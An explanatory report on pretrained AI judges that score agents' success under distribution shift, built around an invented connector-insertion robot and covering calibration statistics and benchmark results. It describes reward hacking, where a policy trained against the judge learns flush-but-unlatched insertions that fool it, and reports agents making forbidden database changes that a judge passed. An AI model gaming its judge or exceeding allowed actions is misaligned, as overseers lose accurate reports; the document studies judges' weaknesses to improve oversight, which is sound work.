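# Using pretrained AI judges to oversee agents in unfamiliar environments

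## What a pretrained judge does and how an environment can be unfamiliar to it

A pretrained AI judge is a language model or vision-language model (VLM, a model that takes images or video together with text) that reads a record of what an AI agent did and judges whether the agent accomplished its task. An agent is a system that acts step by step towards a goal, such as a robot arm or a program that operates a desktop computer. Its *policy* is the rule or model it uses to choose each action. Its *environment* is whatever those actions affect, such as a factory bench, specialist software, or a simulator that computes how a physical scene would unfold. "Pretrained" means the judge learned mostly from internet text and images, before anyone gave it this job.

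A *trajectory* is the record of what an agent observed, did and, for language agents, wrote during one attempt at a task. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, a trajectory is the instruction followed by a series of steps, each pairing a screenshot with the agent's thought and action. A robot's trajectory is mostly video, sometimes with joint angles and contact forces.

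In an invented example, a robot arm on a car-door assembly line has to push a plastic plug into a socket until a small latch snaps shut. A camera films each attempt, and a VLM accepts or rejects it based on the video and the instruction "seat the connector". The factory could use the verdict as a *reward*, so that a training algorithm strengthens the behaviour that led to accepted attempts. It could use the verdict as a *data filter*, keeping only accepted attempts for the next policy to imitate. Engineers could use the share of accepted attempts as a *test score* to compare two policies. Or the judge could run while the arm works and act as an *alarm*, so that a rejection stops the line.

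These uses place different demands on the same model. A judge used as an alarm has to assess an attempt before it is finished. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter needs only to rank whole attempts in roughly the right order. By contrast, when the judge supplies a reward, the policy optimises against it, so training pushes the policy towards cases where the judge errs.

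### Rules, people and pretrained models

The older way to check success was to write a rule in code. For the plug, the rule might require its tip to be within half a millimetre of the bottom of the socket. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, calls such a test on the final state a goal predicate. It explains that these tests are rarely used outside simulators because a physics engine reports the plug's exact position, whereas a camera on a real bench supports only an estimate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the same obstacle for rewards that depend on exact collision data, which is unavailable in the real world. Even with perfect data, somebody has to write a new rule for every task, and for some tasks nobody knows how. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and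 colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an instruction to produce an entertaining story.

People can judge nearly anything that someone can explain to them, and their verdicts come closest to what the task's author meant, but human judging is slow and expensive. Labelling the trajectories in *OSReward*, with three-way annotation and a review of the results, took roughly 800 hours of human work. A factory can train a smaller model to imitate its human labellers, but Du and colleagues note that such models are often accurate only for the fixed tasks and narrow conditions in the labelled data, so a new task requires more labelling.

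A pretrained model can potentially be trained once, at large scale, and then used for many tasks. Du and colleagues framed success detection as a question about a video, "Did the robot successfully…?", and trained Flamingo, an existing VLM, to answer yes or no. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP without extra training. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors (lists of numbers) so that matching pairs point in similar directions. The reward at each moment is the cosine of the angle between the vector for the current image and the vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". This sentence replaces a hand-written reward function. Later judges also return other outputs, such as a percentage of progress or a preference between two attempts.

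With a pretrained judge, the factory no longer bases its verdicts directly on the plug's true position. A rule that reads that position can be badly written, but its author can inspect it. A pretrained judge's verdict is reliable only to the extent that what it learned applies to the case at hand. Wan and colleagues observe that a judge with no task-specific training has to generalize to a new robot before anyone has compared its verdicts with real outcomes on that robot.

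### Notation

Let Y be the true outcome of an attempt: 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let O be the record that the judge receives and g the task description. The judge is then a function J(O, g), with values between 0 and 1, that estimates the probability of success given that record and that task:

J(O, g) ≈ P(Y = 1 | O, g).

To reach a verdict, the judge compares the estimate J with a threshold, such as 0.5, and accepts the attempt if J is higher. Some judges produce a score that must be converted to a probability before it can serve as J. For example, a cosine similarity from CLIP measures resemblance, so an engineer needs labelled cases to work out what probability of success a given similarity corresponds to.

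O often leaves out much of the trajectory. Du and colleagues cut their videos into clips of 211 frames, about seven seconds, and kept one frame per second, which left eight images per clip. A latch that snaps shut in a tenth of a second can do so between two of these images. The latch is then a hidden factor, which is a good reason to treat Y as uncertain even when O is fixed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) notes that much existing theory assumes a function that assigns each input exactly one correct label, while a probability distribution over labels leaves room for hidden factors and labelling mistakes.

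It helps to add one more symbol, S, for what physically happened on the bench, whether or not anything recorded it. The joint distribution of records and outcomes for a given task then breaks into factors:

P(O, Y) = sum over S of P(S) × P(O | S) × P(Y | S).

P(S) describes which events occur and how often, and it depends on the policy and the machinery. P(O | S) describes how events become a record, through cameras, rendering, cropping and frame selection. P(Y | S) is the success rule. Any of the three can differ between the judge's training data and the factory, and such a difference between training and use is called *distribution shift*.

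An agent's policy can be out of distribution when its judge is not, and vice versa. Suppose the factory trains its policy in a simulator that draws the plug as a flat grey block. After a million simulated attempts, the simulator is entirely familiar to the policy. But the judge learned from photographs, and its training data may have included nothing like the grey block. Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that VLM rewards work better in photorealistic environments because those are closer to the VLM's training data. When the same policy moves to the real bench, the situation can reverse. The friction, lighting and motor delays are new to the policy, while the judge receives ordinary camera footage.

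### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

*Appearance shift* is the change from photographs to grey blocks. The same things happen in the scene and the same rule decides success, but the images look unlike the judge's training data. Aljalbout and colleagues define the perception gap in robotics similarly, as how far simulated sensor readings diverge from real ones when the physical state is held fixed. In the notation, P(O) changes and P(Y | O) does not, which statisticians call covariate shift. P(Y | O) is unchanged in the sense that every picture of a grey block resting at the bottom of a grey socket corresponds to a photograph of a plug in the same position, and the two should get the same verdict. The judge's training data may still contain no grey-block images, and so may not determine the right answers for them. The correspondence makes repair possible in principle, either by converting the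 unfamiliar pictures into familiar ones or by training the judge on pictures in the new style.

On the real bench, the judge's only camera is directly overhead, so the plug's housing hides the latch. This is a case of *missing evidence*, meaning that the record does not contain what decides success. Suppose that of 100 attempts, 16 end with the plug visibly crooked and 84 end with it looking flush, and that the latch has caught in 80 of those 84 but not in the other 4. The best possible estimate of the probability that a flush-looking plug has latched is then 80/84, or about 0.95. A judge that accepts every flush-looking plug and rejects every crooked one makes 4 errors per 100 attempts, and no larger model can do better from the same video. In general, the lowest error rate any judge can reach is the average, over records, of the smaller of P(Y = 1 | O) and P(Y = 0 | O). Compared with a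 view that shows the latch, the overhead view changes P(O) and moves P(Y | O) away from 0 and 1.

Improving or restyling the footage so that it looks more familiar to the judge cannot recover evidence the camera never recorded, because the new images are computed from O. It could even make the judge more confident without giving it more evidence. Product photographs tend to show latches closed, so software that makes the footage look more like them might draw a closed latch where the camera recorded only shadow.

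Fixing this requires a new measurement. *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which robots plug in real connectors, combines camera images with force readings because cameras cannot measure contact force directly. The connector manufacturer Molex describes a latch that clicks audibly when the plug is fully inserted, so for that design a microphone might confirm the insertion when a silent video cannot. Without such a measurement, the judge could decline to give a verdict and pass the attempt to a person.

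Under *criterion shift*, the new domain counts different things as success, so the verdict can be wrong even when the record shows everything. Studies of connector insertion already differ in this way. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues, 2026) divides installation into inserting the plug, locking it and verifying electrical contact. The study covered only insertion, and in its car-door set-up it counted 80% of full depth as success, because beyond that point the gripper's fingers would hit the door. Shan and colleagues counted an insertion only when the connector reached its mechanical limit. A plug that stops at 85% would therefore pass the first test and fail the second, even on identical video. The invented factory might be stricter still and require the latch to hold against a tug.

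P(Y | O) can change while P(O) stays the same, which statisticians call concept shift. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), this can arise where people define classes relative to some frame of reference. In manufacturing, for example, ANSI's *Acceptability of Electronic Assemblies (IPC A-610J-2024)* describes an industry standard that sorts electronic products into three classes and sets acceptance criteria for each. A defect in Class 2 is also a defect in the high-performance Class 3, but a Class 3 defect may be acceptable in Class 2, so the same board can pass or fail depending on its intended use.

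*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift for any system that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean. That is probably too pessimistic for a judge that reads instructions. An ordinary classifier has no input for stating a new rule, whereas J takes g. Changing "seat the connector" to "push the plug to its mechanical stop and close the latch" removes part of the shift, provided that somebody in the factory can write the longer rule down and the judge can apply it. Labelled examples can convey what the wording misses, but new unlabelled camera footage can't, however realistic it is.

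*Policy-induced shift* can occur while the bench, the camera and the rule stay the same. When the agent learns or the factory replaces it, different things happen in front of the camera, and only P(S) changes in the formula. The computer-using agents in *OSReward*, for example, vary widely in how they act, how much they write and how they fail, so the benchmark draws its trajectories from many of them.

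A change in P(S) alters only the mix of records if each record is enough to determine its outcome. Otherwise P(Y | O) changes as well, as the overhead camera example shows. Under the old policy, 80 of 84 flush-looking plugs had latched. Suppose a new policy learns to press plugs flush but often stops short of the force that closes the latch. Out of 100 attempts, 50 now latch, 45 look flush without latching and 5 are crooked. A flush-looking plug is now a true success in 50 of 95 cases, about 0.53, but the judge still returns 0.95. Its acceptance rate has risen from 84% to 95% while real success has fallen from 80% to 50%. If the verdicts served as the reward, training would push the policy in this direction, a failure known as reward hacking.

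A milder version is called label shift. The new policy succeeds more or less often than the old one, but its successes still look like the old successes and its failures like the old failures. An engineer who knows the new success rate can then correct J by Bayes' rule without retraining it. The flush but unlatched plugs are not a case of label shift, because the failures have started to look different. Handling them requires either labeling the new policy's own attempts, repeatedly as the policy changes, or limiting how far it trains against the judge. Wan and colleagues also explain that a common method for putting error margins on a judge's scores requires the calibration cases and the cases judged later to come from the same pool, and that training a policy against the judge breaks this condition.

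The four kinds often occur together. Moving from the bench to a crude simulator changes how the plug looks, may leave out the latch, and may replace the factory's rule with a distance threshold. An engineer who notices only the strange images will leave the other two problems unfixed.

### The sim-to-real idea

Robotics researchers have long dealt with one kind of unfamiliarity. Training on real robots is slow and can break them, so researchers train policies in simulators and then move them to hardware, a process called *sim-to-real transfer*. No simulator matches the world exactly, and the differences, called the reality gap, can make a policy that performed well in simulation fail on hardware. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) groups the remedies under three mechanisms. Domain randomisation varies the simulator during training so that the policy learns to tolerate differences.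 Grounding corrects the simulator with measurements from the real system. Adaptation at deployment lets the policy infer its current conditions from recent experience. Some vision methods also convert images between simulated and real styles.

The same methods might also repair a judge, whose problem is easier in some ways. A judge doesn't move anything, so errors in simulated friction or motor delay affect it only through the trajectories they produce. A simulator can also compute a value of Y for every attempt from the plug's exact position, which is expensive to get from human labellers. But while the policy moves from the simulator to the real world, the shift a judge faces varies. For a judge trained on photographs, the simulator is the unfamiliar environment, and a judge of factory work may have to go from internet pictures to a real bench with no simulator involved.

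A result from learning theory that He and Xu use to sort transfer problems suggests where the limits lie. For a classifier that chooses between two labels:

error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + ½d + λ.

Here d measures how far the two sets of inputs differ, relative to the classifiers under consideration, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve across both domains. He and Xu treat the bound only as an analogy for robot policies, whose mistakes change what they observe next. The bound suits a judge of finished recordings better, at least until the judge's verdicts are used to train the policy. Sim-to-real methods for vision mainly address d. If the same video has different labels in the two domains, every classifier must be wrong in one of them, so λ stays large however similar the images become. If the latch is out of view, λ is at least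 the error that the hidden latch causes. It is still unknown how much of a judge's error in a real factory, laboratory or simulator comes from d, which these methods can help reduce, and how much comes from λ.

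## Testing the judge on labelled cases from the new environment

To measure how often a judge is wrong in a new environment, engineers compare its verdicts with the true outcomes of agents' attempts there. Published scores, such as those from the OSReward benchmark, can help them choose which judges to try, but they were measured on other agents in other environments.

### Collecting and labelling the attempts

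Suppose the connector factory has recorded 10,000 attempts and can label only a few hundred. The engineers first settle everything that affects the verdict: the judge's version, its prompt, the frames it receives and the acceptance threshold. If they want to tune any of these, they use a separate set of labelled attempts, because a prompt chosen for its results on the test cases will do better on them than in use. They then draw the test cases at random from the 10,000, so that the sample has the usual mix of shifts, plug batches and cameras.

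The sample needs to include failures that the policy produced itself, because a judge's *fail recall*, the share of true failures it rejects, depends on the mix of failures as well as on the judge. Staging failures, for instance by leaving plugs crooked, makes up for how rarely a good policy fails, but it can change that mix. In the overhead camera example, the judge rejected all 16 crooked plugs and accepted all 4 that looked flush without latching, so its fail recall was 16/20, or 0.80. A test made of staged crooked plugs would have put it at 1.00. Under the later policy, which left 45 plugs flush but unlatched and 5 crooked, the same judge's fail recall was 5/50, or 0.10.

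The people who label the attempts should know more than the judge. If they watch the same overhead video, they will miss the same latches, and the judge will look more accurate than it is. Tugging on each plug gives a better label. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested judges of customer-service agents and gave the human annotators the company's policy and a record of every change to its database. Im also hid the automatic evaluators' verdicts from the annotators, since people tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this as a weakness of its own labels, because the labelling form showed the judge's verdict.

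Scripts and simulators can supply labels with little effort, but somebody has to check a sample of those labels too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases the scoring code had rejected acceptable work, and in the rest the task was broken. The audit found no errors among 24 failures from one benchmark, WorkArena, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%.

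At least two people should label the same attempts independently, so that their agreement can serve as a baseline for the judge's score. Im's two annotators agreed on 84% of 120 episodes about whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69. A judge that matched one annotator 84% of the time would be doing about as well as the other annotator. On whether the agent had complied with company policy, they agreed on only 65%. They met to clarify the criterion and labelled again, which raised agreement to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31. If the factory's labellers agree this poorly, a low score for the judge is weak evidence that the judge is at fault, and the factory should rewrite its success rule before going further.

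The judge should also get the same written rule as the people who label the cases. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examined several papers that tested judges on a standard set of human-rated summaries. It found that these papers gave the judges definitions of fluency and rating scales that differed from those the human raters had used.

The engineers use the labels to measure fail recall and *success recall*, the share of true successes that the judge accepts. They report the two separately because overall accuracy would hide the difference. If 90% of attempts fail, a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate but has a success recall of zero. They also measure both for each type of task and each camera, because an overall fail recall of 0.80 could come from 0.95 with a side camera and 0.65 with the overhead one.

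To help show which kind of unfamiliarity is causing the judge's errors, a second group of people can label the same attempts using only the record the judge received. If they can't find the unlatched plugs either, the evidence is probably missing from the record and the factory needs another measurement. If they find unlatched plugs that the judge missed, the evidence was in the record, and the cause is the unfamiliar appearance, the success rule or the judge's general ability.

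### Correcting the reported success rate

Suppose the judge has a success recall of 0.90 and a fail recall of 0.80 on the test, for a balanced accuracy (the mean of the two) of 0.85. If it then scores 1,000 attempts by a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, it accepts 90 of the 100 successes and 180 of the 900 failures. The reported success rate is therefore 27%. Only a third of the accepted attempts are real successes, so a factory that used this judge to filter data would train its next policy mostly on failures.

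The same arithmetic works backwards. The reported rate combines accepted successes and accepted failures:

reported rate = success recall × true rate + (1 − fail recall) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its two namesakes published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + fail recall − 1) / (success recall + fail recall − 1).

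Here it gives (0.27 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for model judges and supplies a confidence interval for it. The correction applies only to the total, so the factory still can't tell which 90 of the 270 accepted plugs have latched.

Now suppose the factory moves to a new line where the judge's fail recall drops to 0.60, and nobody measures it again. The policy still succeeds 10% of the time. The judge accepts 90 successes and 360 failures per 1,000 attempts, so the measured success rate is 45%. The correction with the old fail recall gives (0.45 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 36%, which is more than three times the true rate. Using the new fail recall gives (0.45 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50, which is the true 10%.

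Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when only the success rate changes, which is the label shift described earlier. The correction requires the judge to accept true successes at the same rate in the new environment as on the labelled cases, and likewise for true failures. They consider this plausible because the judge and its prompt stay the same. That argument is weak for an unfamiliar environment, because the pictures and the ways of failing are new.

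The denominator in the correction is Youden's index, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Any mistake in the numerator grows as the index shrinks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compares two language models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's index was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. When Fiedler applied one shared set of error rates to both models, the corrected comparison put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The uncorrected verdicts had put it 13 points behind, so the correction made the estimate worse. Comparing an old policy with a new one in the factory therefore requires labelled attempts from both.

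The correction can also fail. The recommender audit estimated one of the recalls on a film catalogue from only three labelled cases, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. No correction can recover a defect rate when the judge reports no defects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions, a judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

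### How many labels the test needs

For a recall near r, the number of labelled cases that gives a 95% margin of error of m is about

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / m².

To estimate a fail recall near 0.80 to within 5 percentage points, the factory needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246, labelled failures. Since 90% of attempts fail, a random sample of about 273 attempts will contain that many. It will contain only about 27 successes, so the estimate of success recall will be uncertain by about 11 points either way. To estimate fail recall separately for one camera or task type, the factory needs about 246 labelled failures from that camera or task type.

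The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a batch of plugs has stiff latches, all the attempts with that batch may fail in the same way, and 246 attempts then provide less information than the formula assumes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to compare comments from reviews of 82 scientific papers. It handled a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers, instead of single comments, to compute its margins. The factory could resample whole batches.

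Labelling agent transcripts takes considerable work. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* by Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), three experts reviewed 496 attempts by tool-using agents, which took about 10.8 minutes of expert time per attempt. At that rate, 273 attempts would take about 49 hours.

Once it has those labels, the factory could ignore the judge and report the success rate that people found, which is often the better choice. With 273 random labels, the estimate of a true success rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. If the factory instead uses the labels to estimate the judge's two recalls and then corrects a practically unlimited number of verdicts, the margin is about 6.6 points. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for when the correction gives a smaller margin than the labels alone. If the two recalls are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 even when half of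 all attempts succeed, and must reach about 0.93 when only 10% succeed. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, although one judge was on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different way of combining labels and verdicts wastes less of what the labels contain. In *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), engineers take the judge's acceptance rate on many unlabelled attempts and then add the average error they found on a small labelled sample:

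estimated rate = acceptance rate on unlabelled attempts + (true rate − acceptance rate) on labelled attempts.

If the judge accepts 27% of the unlabelled attempts and 27% of the labelled sample, but only 10% of the labelled sample truly succeeded, the estimated success rate is 27% − 17% = 10%. This calculation doesn't require estimates of the judge's recalls. If fail recall falls to 0.60 on the new line, the judge will accept 45% of a fresh labelled sample from that line, while 10% of the sample will have succeeded. The estimate is then 45% − 35% = 10%, the same as before.

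The plain version trusts the judge fully and can therefore be noisier than the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimated rate = true rate on labelled attempts + λ × (acceptance rate on unlabelled attempts − acceptance rate on labelled attempts).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the best λ for yes-or-no verdicts and prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. For the factory, the best λ is about 0.32. The following margins assume labels for 273 randomly chosen cases, a true success rate of 10%, recalls of 0.90 and 0.80, and enough unlabelled verdicts to make their sampling error negligible.

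| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±3.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.6 |
| PPI | ±4.8 |
| PPI++ | ±3.1 |

With PPI++, the factory's 273 labels give as precise an estimate as about 350 would without the judge. That gain is modest for a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, partly because the success rate is low. If half of the attempts succeeded, the same judge would cut the variance roughly in half.

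All of this depends on the labelled attempts being a random sample of the attempts the factory wants to measure. Suppose the engineers instead reuse a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures. The judge accepts 55% of that set and the true rate is 50%, so PPI subtracts 5 points and turns the reported 27% into 22%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 10%, because the recalls have not changed. Rogan–Gladen is therefore the better method for old labels if only the success rate has changed. If the recalls may have changed too, which is the usual worry in an unfamiliar environment, neither method can be relied on with old labels. Engineers may deliberately label more of some kinds of attempt than others, as Im did, if they record the sampling rates and weight the results to match.

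Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied PPI to robotics in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, using a simulator as the judge. They ran a robot arm on real pick-and-place tasks, repeated the same set-ups in simulation, and used the average difference between real and simulated scores, which they call the rectifier, to correct hundreds of further simulated runs. For one policy, the paired scores had a correlation of 0.72. Sixty real trials plus 700 extra simulations gave an interval 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Getting an equally narrow interval without simulation would have taken over 25% more real trials. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20%.

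When the researchers restricted the second policy to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations did not help. The gap between real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did, so correcting the simulator added more noise than it removed. The method also requires both sets of objects to be drawn at random from one pool, but the real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulations used models from a separate library that the researchers had filtered for similarity. A factory that runs a VLM on its own recordings can avoid this problem by choosing at random which recordings to label.

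### A repeatable verdict can be wrong every time

Running the judge twice on the same recordings takes much less work than labelling them, but high agreement between the runs doesn't show that its verdicts are correct. Chehbouni and colleagues use measurement theory's long-standing distinction between *reliability*, which concerns the random error that makes repeated measurements differ, and *validity*, which concerns the systematic error that repeats each time. A judge that accepts every plug agrees with itself perfectly but is wrong about every plug it should reject.

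Im tested a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini on tau2-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated airline or shop customer and can change the company's database. The benchmark scores each episode by comparing the agent's actions and the final database with an answer key. Over 2,160 episodes, the judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and these made up almost all of the disagreements.

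The benchmark's scoring is open to dispute, so 56.2% is not the judge's accuracy. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 112 of the benchmark's verdicts. The experts overturned 11, of which eight were wrongful fails and three were wrongful passes. In one wrongful fail, an agent correctly told a customer that the remaining flights cost $708, but the answer key required $1,628, which included flights the customer had asked to cancel. In one wrongful pass, a customer wanted to return two orders and the agent only transferred the call, but it passed because the database was supposed to end up unchanged. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known faults. Princeton's page for a cleaned-up version gives examples, such as answer keys that require cancellations the airline's policy forbids. Sierra, the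 company behind the benchmark, has incorporated many corrections to the airline and retail tasks.

Im's human labels help to show how much of the disagreement came from the judge's errors. The annotators agreed with the benchmark's scoring on task correctness in an estimated 81.8% of episodes, and with the judge in 58.4%. Im's figures imply that the judge accepted about 97% of the correctly handled episodes but rejected only about 8% of the others. This gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The labels have limits, since one of the two annotators was Im and the other worked at the same organisation, but errors in them would have to be very large for the judge to be a good one.

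Changing the judge's prompt or model also changed its errors. The annotators found 11 episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, and the original judge passed all of them, with or without the policy document. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of them without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered entirely correct. A simple rule that checked only whether the agent had changed the database in a task that called for a change caught all 11 and failed 2 of the 55. Applying the rule requires knowing which tasks called for a change, which the judge wasn't told. An engineer can't assume that the recalls measured for one combination of model and prompt will hold for another.

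Scores that vary widely when a test is repeated are a warning sign, even though consistency proves little about a judge's accuracy. Vaghasiya and colleagues reran another benchmark, LiveMCPBench, 23 times with the same agent and a model as judge, and the agent's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The scores varied partly because the agent acted differently in each run and partly because the judging process wrote new scoring criteria every time.

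### What engineers can check without labels

Some faults in a judge can be found from its verdicts, without expert labels. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a series of checks to run before asking experts for labels, and they tried most of them on five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing scores, scores off the scale, and judges that gave every answer the same score. They also compared cheaper judges with commercial ones and tested whether any judge favoured models from its own family. The checks uncovered answers that had been cut off, and one judge's accusations of false content that no other judge supported. The researchers have not yet carried out the last stage, expert grading, and they acknowledge that until they do, the judges could all share the same bias.

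Disagreement between two judges gives an engineer more information about their error rates than agreement does. When they give opposite verdicts on the same plug, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of attempts, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one judge errs on 15% or more. If they never disagree, they have the same error rate, but it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

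Engineers can also make cases whose answers they know in advance. For example, the judge must reject a recording that stops before the plug reaches the socket, or one that shows a different task. A judge that accepts such recordings is not ready for a labelled test. A judge that rejects them may still miss subtler failures, such as a latch that has not quite caught, which are usually harder to spot.

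The acceptance rate provides another check, which can also serve as an alarm while the judge is in use. A judge with a success recall of 0.90 and a fail recall of 0.80 should accept between 20% and 90% of a large set of attempts, whatever the true success rate. If it accepts 12%, at least one of the recalls has changed. But many changes leave the rate inside that range. The 45% from the new factory line could mean that fail recall has dropped to 0.60 and the policy succeeds 10% of the time, or that the recalls are unchanged and the policy succeeds 36% of the time. Scoring more attempts would not tell these explanations apart, because both predict the same acceptance rate. Fifty labelled failures would usually be enough, because the judge would accept about 20 of them in the first case and about 10 in the second.

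## How well judges assess robot tasks, real and simulated

Published balanced accuracies for robot judges range from about 0.50, the score expected from guessing, to above 0.95. The highest scores come from tests whose robot and tasks closely match the judge's training data.

In 2023 Du and colleagues ran an early test of AI judges in unseen conditions. Without further training, the pretrained model Flamingo did little better than guessing when it judged recordings from a simulated household. They therefore fine-tuned it on labelled recordings and compared it with a specialised classifier for each setting. On household tasks that neither model had seen, Flamingo reached a balanced accuracy of 59.3% and the specialised classifier 49.9%. They also tested both on recordings of a real arm inserting and removing gears. When the footage came from a back camera instead of the front one used in training,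 Flamingo's score fell by 5 to 8 points, depending on the task, and the specialised classifiers' scores fell by 12 to 48. Extra objects in the scene lowered Flamingo's score by at most 4.5 points. Du and colleagues concluded that judges built on pretrained models are probably better suited to open and changing settings.

The gear test changed only the camera or the clutter and kept the same arm, gears and labelling rule. Chen (2026) reported in *RoboJev* that a fine-tuned judge scored 95.2% on 268 new attempts, all by one model of robot arm. Du and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned Flamingo on videos of people doing everyday tasks, where nearly everything varies. It scored 99% on its training clips and 62% on new videos.

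### A test across fourteen sources

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) used one procedure to test judges across many robots, tasks and laboratories. It gathered 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and 2 simulated, and kept each source's success labels. It drew roughly equal numbers of successes and failures where possible. About 75% of the failures happened naturally. People staged the rest or made them by altering recordings, which can leave traces that a judge learns to recognise.

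The 13 judges were six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for general robot work and five built to detect robot failures. Each received the instruction and either the video or 32 frames from it, and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it misjudged about one attempt in four. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.75 and GPT-4o 0.69. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

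The scores behind the average vary widely between sources. Gemini scored 0.90 on one source and 0.60 on two others. The specialised failure detectors did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest, and none beat the model it was fine-tuned from.

One of these detectors, RoboFAC-7B, shows how a published score can mislead. Its developers reported 80.6% accuracy, but 79.7% of their test recordings were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, the detector rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

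### Seeing contact

The judges did worst on REASSEMBLE, where a person remotely controls a robot arm to assemble and take apart components on a standard test board. No judge scored above 0.60 in the main comparison, and the average was 0.52. With 124 attempts, the margin of error on the top score is about 9 points either way. These recordings are the most similar in FailBench to the connector factory, because the outcome often depends on whether two parts have joined properly. The point where they join may take up a few dozen pixels in a view of the whole workspace.

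Gemini scored 0.89 on PhAIL, where an arm moves items from one bin to another. PhAIL and REASSEMBLE both use Franka arms and provide an external and a wrist view, so the type of robot can't explain the gap between the scores on the two datasets. In 61 of the 67 PhAIL failures, the robot ran out of time, which is probably easy to see from where the items are.

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that a judge's accuracy depends more on the visual evidence a task requires than on the robot or the domain. Judges do well when they only need to see which object moved, but poorly when they need to see whether contact was made. If that is right, unfamiliar pictures are not the main problem, because a judge that recognises the arm, the board and the peg may still be unable to tell whether the peg is fully in.

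The support for this conclusion is only suggestive. The researchers read a small share of the errors without a fixed protocol, and they did not label the attempts by the kind of evidence required. REASSEMBLE also differs from PhAIL in other ways, including how much a judge must know about the parts. FailBench has no scores for people watching the same videos, which would show how often the decisive contact was visible. Cropping the video to the decisive region raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points, so the videos did contain some evidence that Gemini had missed.

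### Which way judges lean when in doubt

The reasoning Gemma wrote before its verdicts suggests that it leans towards "success". Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma often identified the doubtful point and then accepted the attempt anyway. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty, but Gemma described the apple as clearly visible inside. In another, which Gemma also accepted, the gripper seems to hold some grapes in one camera view, but two other views show them still on the table. Gemma's reasoning was longer for wrong verdicts than for correct ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464, so the errors did not come from reasoning too briefly about hard cases.

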